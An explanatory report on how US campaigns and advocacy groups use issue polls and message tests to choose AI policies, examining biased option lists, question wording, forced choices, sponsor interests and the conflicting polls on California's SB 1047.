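# Choosing AI policies by polling and message testing: how it is done and how it goes wrong

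## How polls and message tests come to decide which AI policies are proposed

Poll-based selection of AI policy means choosing which AI laws and programmes to propose by how well they do in surveys of the public. Campaigns, advocacy groups and companies in the United States use it for proposals ranging from job guarantees for workers replaced by AI to safety rules for the most capable models. The practice was widespread in the 2026 midterm elections. *The AI Election* (2026), an advert count by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, lists 136 races for Congress or governor with political adverts on themes such as data centres, "Big Tech" and children's safety online. From 2020 to 2024, by the group's count, Democrats and their allies ran two adverts that mentioned Big Tech.

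Tech Oversight says campaigns poll, test and vet a message before they spend heavily on it, and it treats the agreement of so many campaigns as decisive evidence that this message works. The agreement is weaker evidence than that, because the campaigns probably did not all do their own research. A party firm can run one test and send the results to everybody. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, sent its memo *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) to "Interested Parties".

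An *issue poll* asks people whether they support or oppose a policy. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, a September 2024 release from the AI Policy Institute, reports one such poll of 1,018 likely voters. After pollsters described a California bill on safety requirements for developers of large AI models, 62% supported it and 25% opposed it.

A *message test* compares wordings, arguments or adverts by how they affect respondents or how much they appeal to them. Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, proposed one on the funding site Manifund. Different groups of respondents would see messages about different AI harms, such as job losses, surveillance or human extinction, and the researchers would then compare how willing each group was to sign a petition or join a campaign.

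*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), although it was gaining importance faster than any other.

A *catastrophic-risk measure* is a policy meant to prevent very large harms from AI, such as mass-casualty attacks or loss of human control. One example is a government-designed test to ensure that AI models are safe. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured such a test in a survey covered in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

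### From a long list to a platform

The process usually starts with a list of candidate policies. Pollsters ask whether people support each policy and how high a priority it is, then run some kind of persuasion test. Each step eliminates some policies, and those that remain go into a platform, a bill or an advertising campaign.

Choosing which policies to test eliminates more policies than any other step and leaves the least record, because a policy left off the list never gets a score. Pollsters tend to fill the list with what politicians have already proposed. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, took nearly all its questions from bills in Congress or proposals by the executive branch. Using existing proposals keeps the questions realistic but excludes ideas with no sponsor in Washington.

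The support question is supposed to remove unpopular policies. A bar of 50% removes surprisingly few. The same researchers surveyed over 40,000 Americans on fourteen topics and found majorities of both Democrats and Republicans behind 106 policies. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats, asked about four policies on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, and all four cleared half:

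| Policy | Support, all respondents | Support, Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies must pay the full cost of their data centres' power | 69.7% | 42% |
| The same, and the power must be clean | 58.4% | 24% |
| A mandatory pause on new AI data centres | 58.2% | 22% |
| AI companies voluntarily build their own power stations | 55.9% | 93% |

So in practice, policies are chosen by how they rank in polls, which can remove the conditions from a policy as easily as it can remove the whole policy. Someone who wanted the highest support here would keep the requirement to pay and drop the clean-energy condition, which lowers support by eleven points.

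Pollsters can ask about priorities to screen out policies that people favour but do not much care about. After the midterms, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). AI would therefore be near the top of a platform based on the crackdown question but absent from one based on the vote question.

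Voters' concern can also decide which of two AI issues a group campaigns on. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes polls that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together commissioned in four swing districts. Voters there were less concerned about data-centre controversies than about preemption, meaning a federal law that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. The group then planned $4 million of adverts attacking four Republican members of Congress for a 2025 vote to block state AI laws.

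Persuasion tests come last. They measure whether hearing about a policy changes anyone's vote, which it may not do even if the policy is popular and voters care about it. The Center for American Progress tested seven pitches for one policy, public money for states that freeze or lower electricity rates, and scored each by how far it moved respondents towards a Democratic candidate for the House. A pitch about immediate relief from high bills gained 1.8 percentage points, and one about building more power supply gained 1.1. Every pitch was for the same policy, so the test could only rule out arguments for it. A gap of 0.7 points is a weak basis even for that, particularly as the Center's tables give no sample size.

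Groups other than the campaign that paid for the research then use its results. The Economic Security Project's policy paper *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck that ends with scores for how much different videos increase support for Democrats. Some strategists also defend the whole process on principle. Their view, called popularism, is that parties should campaign on what polls well and say little about what does not.

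### Choosing policies, choosing words, pressing lawmakers

Only some polling is used to choose policies. The pause on data centres was probably chosen this way. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that midterm candidates in both parties took it up in response to voters turning against the projects, and cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. But it is hard for outsiders to prove that a poll changed a politician's position. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, thought the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania were growing more sceptical in response to public resistance, but admitted, as Mills noted, that he had not seen their internal polling.

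Politicians can also settle the policy first and use polls to find words for it. The political scientists Jacobs and Shapiro argued in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that American politicians mostly use polls this way. They studied President Clinton's health care plan of 1993–94 and the Republican Congress that followed it under Newt Gingrich. In both cases, they found that leaders pursued what they and their party's activists already wanted, and used polls and focus groups to find arguments and symbols that might win public support. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk", and quote consultants from both parties who freely admitted that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

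Crafted talk often failed. Support for Clinton's health care plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, and Jacobs and Shapiro concluded that crafted talk works better against a proposal than for one. They also acknowledged exceptions in which polls did influence decisions, such as raising the minimum wage in the summer of 1996, shortly before a presidential election.

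This probably carries over to AI only in part. Clinton and Gingrich led parties whose activists had firm views on health care and the size of government, but the parties had no such history with AI. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, called AI "a jump ball" at the start of the 2026 campaign because voters did not know which party to trust. A poll can do more to shape the policy itself when a party has fewer commitments to protect. Still, the group's newest project is about wording. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports an initial budget of $1.1 million for research on how to talk with voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election. The group had already spent $6.5 million in the midterms on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation.

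Other organisations publish polls to press lawmakers, and the AI Policy Institute has been unusually open about doing so. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, with which the institute introduced itself in 2023, drew on a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters in which 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. The institute wrote that it existed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and that it would concentrate on preventing catastrophe and extinction, while much of the public discussion was about jobs. It now describes itself more mildly, as an independent research organisation whose polling helps decisions "account for public priorities and concerns". Its director, Daniel Colson, runs a separate non-profit that does the lobbying.

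A sponsor's aims can influence a number of this kind. In one early exercise, the institute used a survey of 1,118 voters to grade AI bills by how well they matched public sentiment, according to Axios' *How AI policy aligns with what voters want*. But it scored the bills on attributes that closely resembled its own goals, such as how far they discouraged high-risk uses of AI and limited the spread of dangerous systems.

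### Who pays for the numbers

Party research firms want to win votes for their party. For its gas-price memo, Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages on 5,474 people over four days and ranked them by how well they moved voters towards a Democratic candidate. A policy that would do a great deal of good but change no votes would score zero on that scale. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismissed the firm's AI survey as a party messaging document. That is a fair description of the survey's purpose, but whether any particular answer in it is wrong depends on how the question was worded.

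Safety advocates want proof that the public shares their worry, and lately they also want the public to act on it. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab observes that majorities already tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, but hardly anyone demonstrates or joins a group. It therefore judges a message by whether it gets people to act.

Family and consumer groups usually publish when a bill is moving. The National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) came out as Congress advanced a children's online safety bill that the group considered a gift to the industry. In 2025, when the budget bill before Congress contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 52% of voters said the ban made them less likely to support the whole bill, a finding that could worry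 legislators.

Industry associations want rules that suit their members, who differ from one association to another. A poll paid for by the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, found that 71% of Americans think large technology companies have too much power. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) described the findings as "clearly aligned" with the association.

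Two polls from November 2025 show how much different sponsors' results on preemption can differ. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported that 57% of voters opposed Congress using a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI, while 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans*, from TechNet, an association of technology executives, reported that 75% wanted a single national AI policy.

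The two results do not strictly conflict, since a person can want a national policy and still object to Congress blocking state laws in a defence bill. In the full questionnaire, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), respondents chose twice between one national policy and fifty state policies, with no "don't know" option. The first time, 71% chose the national policy. Respondents then went through a series of statements, most of them in favour of a national standard, and the second time 75% chose it. TechNet publicised the second figure.

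University centres have less of a stake in the results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a poll of 1,330 people on whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Of those polled, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% were not sure.

### The case for asking voters

None of this makes it wrong to consult the public. Jacobs and Shapiro, who documented the manipulation, also defend responsiveness. They find it "surely odd in a democracy" to treat following public opinion as disreputable, and they think elites use the word "pandering" to belittle it. They believe the public's preferences give policymakers broad directions and sometimes specific instructions, which policymakers should generally follow.

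Polling is also a check on insiders' preferences. When the AI Policy Institute launched, it complained that most people in the AI field were either academics or had a vested interest in advancing the technology. The same criticism applies to safety advocates, whose priorities come from a small community that can easily mistake its own concerns for everyone's.

Public opinion also affects whether a policy lasts. A law that voters dislike gives the next majority a reason to repeal it, so a proposer who ignores opinion may pass a law only to see it repealed. The nearest AI example is the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which was dropped before it became law. The House passed it in May 2025, a bipartisan backlash followed, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Curi recounted. But by November, according to the Institute for Family Studies, the House majority leader was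 interested in attaching preemption to the defence bill and the White House was backing it.

Even Jacobs and Shapiro accept that leaders must occasionally defy ill-informed public opinion and answer for it afterwards. One of their examples is Franklin Roosevelt arming merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War.

The case for polling is harder to make for AI than for most subjects. The policies are technical, and new enough that a third of Annenberg's respondents could not say which level of government should take the lead. Most voters rank AI well below other issues. Some of the harms also have not happened yet. People can judge a promise to lower their electricity bill because they know what they pay now, but nobody has lived through a mass-casualty attack planned with AI, so respondents asked about preventing one have to give an opinion on a forecast.

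## Drawing up the list of policies to test

Respondents can only choose among the answers a pollster gives them. People tend to forget this when they quote a result such as "54% want the government to create jobs", which sounds like a finding about everything the government might do. The slide deck on AI and affordability that Blue Rose Research released in March 2026 shows the problem well. The firm published its wording and sample sizes, and people with very different politics objected to its questions.

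### The March 2026 deck

The deck combines four surveys, all run on online panels:

| Dates | Respondents | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 December 2025 | 6,265 | Cost of living, and whether the economy is rigged |
| 22–25 January 2026 | 8,559 | General views of AI |
| 10 March 2026 | 2,716 | Trust in leaders' assurances about AI |
| 11 March 2026 | 6,594 | Fears about jobs, and what the government should do |

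The AI policy questions all come from the last survey. In the main question, respondents chose which approach the government should prioritise to protect Americans from job losses driven by AI. Of these respondents, 54% chose creating good-paying jobs, 17% chose direct income support, 15% said the government should not intervene, and 14% were not sure.

The 54% is the share of people who put jobs ahead of cash. Anyone who wanted both had to pick one, so support for cash payments could be far higher than 17%. The winning option, that the government "ensure there are new jobs available", could mean hiring people directly, subsidising employers or just trying to make the economy grow, so someone could choose it and still oppose a job guarantee.

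The firm then asked how to pay for a programme to protect workers. A tax on the companies that profit most from AI got 49%, a tax on fortunes above $50 million got 27%, and 25% were not sure. This time the firm did not offer "neither" as an answer, so people who opposed any new tax or preferred general taxation could only choose "not sure". Trump voters picked the company tax slightly more often than Harris voters (50% to 47%), but this may only mean that they disliked the wealth tax more.

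Blue Rose published no questions about retraining or unemployment insurance, which already pays laid-off workers for a limited time. It also published none about safety rules for advanced models, or about any other response to two worries it had measured in January. That omission is odd, because 69% of the January respondents thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, and 57% thought AI was advancing too fast.

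On another slide, the firm wrote that too many conversations about AI concern "policy specifics, timelines, regulation", and that to voters this is "missing the point". That may be true, but the published questions could not have shown it, because none offered AI regulation as a choice.

Another list from the same month, in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), gave a different impression. The firm prepared it for the climate coalition America Is All In. The best message for candidates for governor was a promise to require human oversight of high-stakes decisions about health care, job applications and legal rights, followed by safeguards against AI fraud. Both messages propose fairly specific regulation. An attack on "Trump and Big Tech Billionaires" over data centres scored at the 30th percentile, and the firm warned that abstract ideas such as fairness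 and corruption worked less well. Yet in the affordability deck it reported that "AI-specific populism" did more for Democrats than other topics. The results need not contradict each other, since one deck scored short pitches and the other scored videos. But a strategist who read only one deck would write a different platform depending on which one it was.

The affordability deck ends with the script of one of those videos, an advert for an "American Stability Plan". It opens with the claim that within five years AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". The plan then promises three things:

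- a guaranteed new job for anyone who loses one to AI, with income protected up to $250,000;
- guaranteed family health care with no premiums;
- protected housing for anyone willing to work.

The advert promises jobs, income and a housing guarantee, paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Two slides earlier, respondents had to choose between jobs and income, and none of the published questions mentions a housing guarantee. So even if the advert scored very highly in Blue Rose Research's video tests, a campaign would not know whether viewers liked the job guarantee, the health care or the tax, or were just frightened by the opening line.

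Readers are even less likely to notice which options a poll left out once other people quote its numbers. In a poll reported by the Economic Security Project, voters chose which of two government priorities was more important. Funding new jobs and basic needs for displaced workers, even at some cost to tech companies' profits, got 58%. Incentives for tech companies to keep innovating, even if that let them "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", got 20%. The Economic Security Project reported that 58% of voters agreed the first should be the government's "top priority". Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* gave both options, but cut the words about limiting profits from the pro-worker one.

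### Objections from the left and from a technology think tank

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, thought the questions were more interesting than the answers. In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), he objected to their assumption that AI's effects on the distribution of income call for new policies. He thinks "boring, well-established" social democratic policies will do. He treats AI's direct effects on things like education and leisure separately, saying it is hard to know in advance what to do about them and each problem will probably need its own solution.

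Bruenig is right that the list gave no good option to respondents who simply wanted better versions of existing benefits. Those benefits might not be enough, however. Unemployment insurance is meant to support people until they find their next job, so it fits badly if there are no next jobs, though Bruenig has in mind a much larger welfare state than the American one. His argument also doesn't justify leaving out a safety rule. An AI system helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack would be a direct effect in his sense, and no welfare programme prevents that.

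The strongest of ITIF's half a dozen charges against the deck concerns the advert. ITIF wrote that the 75% figure has "no credible empirical basis" and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation" by measuring how well it moves voters. This is hard to rebut, because the script does not say who made the projection and the deck gives no source. That omission should bother even people who expect automation on that scale.

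ITIF also called the questions false choices, because they assume that workers can gain only if tech companies lose. It cited economic research finding that technology that raises productivity broadly raises living standards. In the firm's defence, somebody has to pay for help to displaced workers, and stating that cost makes a question a tougher test of support. But respondents who chose the pro-industry option had to accept job losses as well as company profits, so few were likely to choose it whatever they thought about taxing AI companies.

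The charge of priming is weaker. ITIF says the pollsters planted the idea of a rigged economy before measuring people's views, then treated the 64% who agreed with it as confirmation. But the 64% comes from the December survey, and the answers on AI policy come from a separate survey the following March. The December question also offered the opposite view, that things are mostly fair for everyone, and 26% chose it. The line about new technology stacking the deck, which ITIF quoted as part of the priming, comes from a summary slide written for readers rather than respondents. However, Blue Rose did not give the order of its March questions, so respondents may have seen a series of items about job losses before the policies.

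ITIF then accused the firm of burying a balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, and leading with the 69% who fear superhuman AI. Both figures are on the same slide, under the heading that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF left out another question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which pessimists outnumber optimists by 39% to 18%.

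ITIF had a better case when it said that the deck blends anger about prices with worry about AI. Blue Rose wrote that voters see "one unified threat", but no question in the deck tested whether they do. Blue Rose's climate deck has some evidence for a link, though not a strong one. People who expected AI to worsen the cost of living outnumbered those who expected it to help by 17 points. For the number of jobs in the country, the gap was 49 points. ITIF also said that median wages had grown modestly, but this does not contradict the poll. Polls are a good way to find out whether people feel their lives have become less affordable, and in December 61% said theirs had over the past year.

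ITIF thought the poll should have been about how badly governments help people who lose their jobs to technology or trade get back into work. That would be a useful addition to the list, but ITIF already has what it calls a "comprehensive agenda" on the subject, so it was proposing a question whose answer it already promotes.

All three parties have a stake. Blue Rose works for Democrats. ITIF gets part of its money from large technology companies of the kind that would pay the most popular tax in the poll. Bruenig has argued for a bigger welfare state for years and thinks AI warrants one. Their interests explain which faults each noticed, but each charge still has to be checked against the questionnaire.

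### What other lists contain

The same firm had found a preference for jobs over cash before March, in a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti, who advised President Biden on economic policy, reported in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they preferred a job guarantee to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the guarantee. Ramamurti concluded that policymakers should spend more time working out what a job guarantee would look like.

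Two large surveys, using two scenarios, provide decent evidence that Americans prefer work to cash when those are the choices. But both surveys offered much the same two options. One of Ramamurti's readers pointed out that a shorter working week was missing, and another asked whether the survey had covered what people would want if they were disabled. It is also unclear what the guaranteed jobs, the winning policy, would consist of in a scenario where machines did nearly everything.

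In the earlier survey, a plurality also said every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems, and even more wanted AI companies' profits shared with the public. Ramamurti cautioned that these questions did not test specific policies. Still, public ownership had polled well, and the March funding question left it out, offering only two taxes.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used a broader list. They surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and November 2024, to find out whether voters wanted policies that promote technological change, restrain it or compensate people for its effects. Respondents could pick as many of nine policies as they liked, in random order. Sorted by those three aims, the nine are roughly:

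- **Promote:** tax credits and subsidies for innovation.
- **Restrain:** a tax on firms that use robots, breaking up big tech companies, and stronger regulation of AI and social media.
- **Compensate:** a minimum wage, a universal income, lower taxes on labour, more generous unemployment benefits, and education and training.

This list of nine policies fixes several of the faults in the March questions. It includes unemployment benefits and an option for people who think AI is good and want more of it. But the regulation option was about privacy, data collection and face recognition, and nothing on the list dealt with dangerous models. Just before seeing the list, respondents had written down their own arguments for or against government action. One sample answer in the researchers' coding instructions is "Should: could destroy Earth and human civilization", and anyone who wrote that then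 saw no policy that would prevent it.

The gap may have affected the results. Of respondents who had read no political statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, but support for regulation, redistribution and education rose only slightly, and it rose about as much after an optimistic statement. Perhaps some of the people alarmed by the pessimistic statement wanted a policy the survey didn't list, but the results don't rule out other explanations, such as people wanting action without having a particular policy in mind.

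In August 2026, the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) published results for a much longer list in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*. According to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, the people behind CSAIP include David Shor, whose firm Blue Rose works with it, and Stef Feldman, a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations. CSAIP tested 79 economic policies, including wage insurance and a national investment fund, and gave respondents short arguments for and against each one. After the arguments, 61 of the 79 still had more supporters than opponents.

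This answers much of Bruenig's complaint. CSAIP included ordinary economic policies that do not mention AI, as a baseline for the new ones, and found strong support for strengthening the existing safety net. Job and training policies did better than policies in the other three areas it covered, which were taxes, income support, and ownership and governance. CSAIP also said that the most popular policies may not be the best ones. Rules for dangerous models fall outside all four areas. That is reasonable for a centre concerned with the economy, but it means the ranking does not cover AI policies in general.

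Groups with other interests test other policies. The AI Policy Institute told potential donors that its polls show majorities across party lines in favour of AI safety regulation. The New Republic reported that a poll for Working Families Power, a partner of the left-wing Working Families Party, found working-class support for taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and for temporary limits on data centres. These results don't show whether voters would rank a safety test for AI models above or below job retraining, because nobody put both on the same list.

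### How splitting an option changes the winner

A complete list can still mislead if respondents have to pick one item, because the result then depends on how finely the author divides the options. Suppose 100 people choose what the government should do about AI job losses. A second pollster asks the same 100 people, but splits the jobs option in two:

| Option | First pollster | Second pollster |
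|---|---|---|
| Create jobs | 45 | – |
| Hire people into public jobs | – | 24 |
| Pay private employers to hire | – | 21 |
| Give people cash | 35 | 35 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 20 |

The first pollster reports that the public wants jobs and the second that it wants cash, even though nobody changed their mind. In the second poll, the jobs supporters split between two versions of their policy, as voters do when two similar candidates run against a third.

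How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. In the March poll, the 54% for creating jobs would have had to split evenly among four options for each to fall below the 17% for income support, so jobs would probably have won under most reasonable wordings. The tax result is more fragile. If the 49% who chose the company tax had split evenly between a tax on AI profits and a levy on each job replaced, each would have had 24.5%, and the wealth tax would have come first with 27%.

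Letting people pick as many options as they like, as Battiston and colleagues did, mostly solves this. If the 45 jobs supporters in the example accept both versions, each version gets 45 and still beats cash. But nobody has to give anything up, so the pollster learns less about which policy people would choose if there were money for only one. The problem can also return when policies are grouped for analysis. The researchers put four policies under "redistribution" and one under "education", which gives redistribution an advantage if an analyst counts everyone who picked at least one policy in a group.

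The results of one-on-one matchups also depend on what else is on the list. When Blue Rose Research showed respondents random pairs of concerns about data centres, higher utility costs won 64% of their matchups. Adding a few concerns that hardly anyone cares about would raise that figure.

A single item can also combine policies that respondents would rather judge separately, and its score then doesn't show which of them people liked. A reader of CSAIP's results asked what "Guaranteed Health Coverage (Public Option)" meant, since a guarantee of coverage and a public insurance plan are different policies.

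### Building a better list

The policies on a list should come from people who disagree with one another. *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* contains proposals from a task force that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) ran with the chip maker NVIDIA, and one of its stated aims is American competitiveness. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that labour unions run a rebuilt system of unemployment benefits and retraining. A list drawn from only one of these would leave out much of what the other side cares about. Safety researchers and people who think the government should do nothing should also nominate policies. It also helps to let each camp describe its own policy and have the others check the description for salesmanship.

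Respondents can also suggest policies. A pollster can first ask an open question about what, if anything, the government should do, add the answers that come up repeatedly to the list, and then test the list on a new sample. This would have caught the fear of catastrophe in the three-country survey. Respondents will not suggest technical measures that few people have heard of, so the pollster still needs experts.

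A checklist of policy types helps to find policies missing from the list. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses to AI's effects on work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Checking the March questions against those headings would have shown that none of the questions covered a policy to slow AI down. Because the headings were designed for jobs, a list about AI policy in general needs at least one more, for preventing dangerous uses and loss of control.

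Each policy then needs a rough cost, an explanation of who would run it, and a note on whether the government has the legal power to do it. The advert for the American Stability Plan, for example, gives no cost, only the assurance that corporations and billionaires will pay "their fair share". The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so losing 75% of them would displace 120 million people. Replacing an income of $50,000 for each would take $6 trillion a year, not far below total federal spending of roughly $7 trillion. An economy automated to that extent might produce far more to tax, which might make the plan affordable.

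Because the cost depends so heavily on how many jobs disappear, one estimate is not enough. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* describes a plan by the Windfall Trust for working groups in several countries to examine economic policies under different AI scenarios, which is the right approach. The same page describes a Tax Foundation assessment of AI taxes for neutrality, simplicity, transparency, stability and economic efficiency. These criteria are sensible, but none covers who ends up paying, which voters are likely to care about a great deal. The people who choose the screening criteria can keep policies off the list, just as the people who nominate policies can.

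The pollster should keep a record of every proposed policy left out of the survey, who proposed it, and why it was left out. Some reasons are harmless, such as that the policy duplicates another. If the reason is that a policy is too expensive, the record should include a cost figure. "Voters would never go for it" is a guess about public opinion, and usually a reason to test the policy. If a safety rule was left out because the sponsor only works on jobs, the pollster should record that, so that a campaign reading the results a year later doesn't assume the rule was unpopular. CSAIP has already published the results for its policies and invited people to send in more ideas. It could also publish the ideas it receives but decides not to test.

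## Wording the question

The pollster has to describe each policy on the list in a few sentences, which are often all that respondents know about it. Over nine days in August 2024, two pollsters surveyed Californians about the same AI safety bill. One found 65% in favour and the other 28%.

A *framing effect* happens when people answer differently because a question presents the same policy in a different way. Framing accounts for part of the gap in California. The rest probably comes from a description so inaccurate that respondents were judging a different law.

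### Agreeing and choosing

In the 1970s, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured how far wording can move answers by using split samples, in which random groups of respondents get different versions of a question. In one experiment from their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a second group, about 57% agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame, so a campaign could have published a majority for either side. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% chose individuals.

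The two majorities come from *acquiescence bias*, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey offers. AI pollsters still ask people whether they agree with a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, between 82% and 86% agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control. One statement combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with a demand that Congress address it. Respondents who doubted the claim but saw no harm in Congress looking into it could not answer accurately.

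The institute also asked about federal oversight of AI in eight questions that gave respondents an alternative or an opposing argument. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, according to its summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Acquiescence may not explain the whole difference, because the policies also differed, and hardly anyone would oppose an off switch for powerful AI, however the question was worded.

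A *forced choice* makes respondents pick between two or more statements written by the pollster. This removes the temptation to agree with everything, but the result then depends on the alternative, as with Blue Rose Research's choice between jobs and cash. The June survey shows by how much, because the institute put three approaches to AI regulation against each other in pairs:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
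|---|---|---|---|
| Required guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or required guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The same people answered all three questions, and the institute described the ban in almost the same words both times. A group that wanted a ban could truthfully report 63% support, and one that opposed it could report 21%. Support for banning new data centres in the respondent's community also fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails.

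The institute concluded that voters mainly reject having no rules, which seems right. But it made guardrails sound attractive by describing them as measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, without mentioning that they might not work. People who favour a ban usually do so because they doubt that such measures would work.

Mentioning a policy's downside usually lowers support for it. Opponents of AI regulation often warn that it would let China get ahead, and the polling firm Change Research asked American voters about that trade-off in February 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters consistently chose rules, even at the risk of losing America's lead. But losing a technological lead is rather abstract, and respondents might mind a higher bill more.

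Pollsters can also lend a policy authority by attributing it to experts. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. The question began "Some experts have proposed", but it did not name the experts or mention that others think a pause would be a mistake.

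The order of the answers also matters. People tend to favour the early options when they read a list and the late ones when they hear it. AP-NORC (2024), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, reversed the answers to one question for half its sample, so that order effects roughly cancelled out. Pollsters can rotate arguments for and against a policy in the same way.

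### Three polls on one California bill

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to make safety plans for preventing mass damage or casualties. It would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, if the developer had ignored its own plan or fallen short of industry best practice.

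Three polls from that summer have published wordings. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,000 Californians in July, and its questions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports the results. For its September poll, described earlier, the AI Policy Institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who opposed the bill.

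| | Institute, July | Bold Decision, August | Institute and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification; creates a state board |
| Who it covers | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
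| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm, if the company was careless | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Civil actions by the attorney general |
| Case for | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Case against | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | Power concentrated in few companies, harm to open-source AI |
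| Whose case comes last | Opponents' | Opponents' | Supporters' |
| Support / oppose | 59% / 20% | 28% / 46% | 62% / 25% |

Bold Decision never told respondents that the bill was about safety. The phrase "small startup companies" is the worst part of its question, because few startups could spend $100 million on training one model. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, reported that this was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also says opponents misrepresented which developers the bill covered. A spokeswoman for the California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the poll, told the Prospect that the question's language came directly from the bill. The bill did contain large penalties, but startups were not the likely target.

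The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" is also misleading, since a company could get into trouble for ignoring its own safety plan. The agency was at least a real proposal at the time. When the institute described it in July as a division to oversee compliance with safety requirements, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it. That was the lowest support for any of the eight parts of the bill the institute tested, and Bold Decision had opened with this part and made it sound worse.

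One question earlier, respondents had also read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had roughly 18 million jobs. Rosenblatt attributed the forecast only to "experts". Anyone who believed the forecast had a strong reason to reject a law that might drive the industry away.

After all this, only 46% of respondents opposed SB 1047. The poll is some evidence of how voters react to the opponents' case when nobody answers it, which the Chamber might want to know before buying adverts, but it's poor evidence of what Californians thought of the bill.

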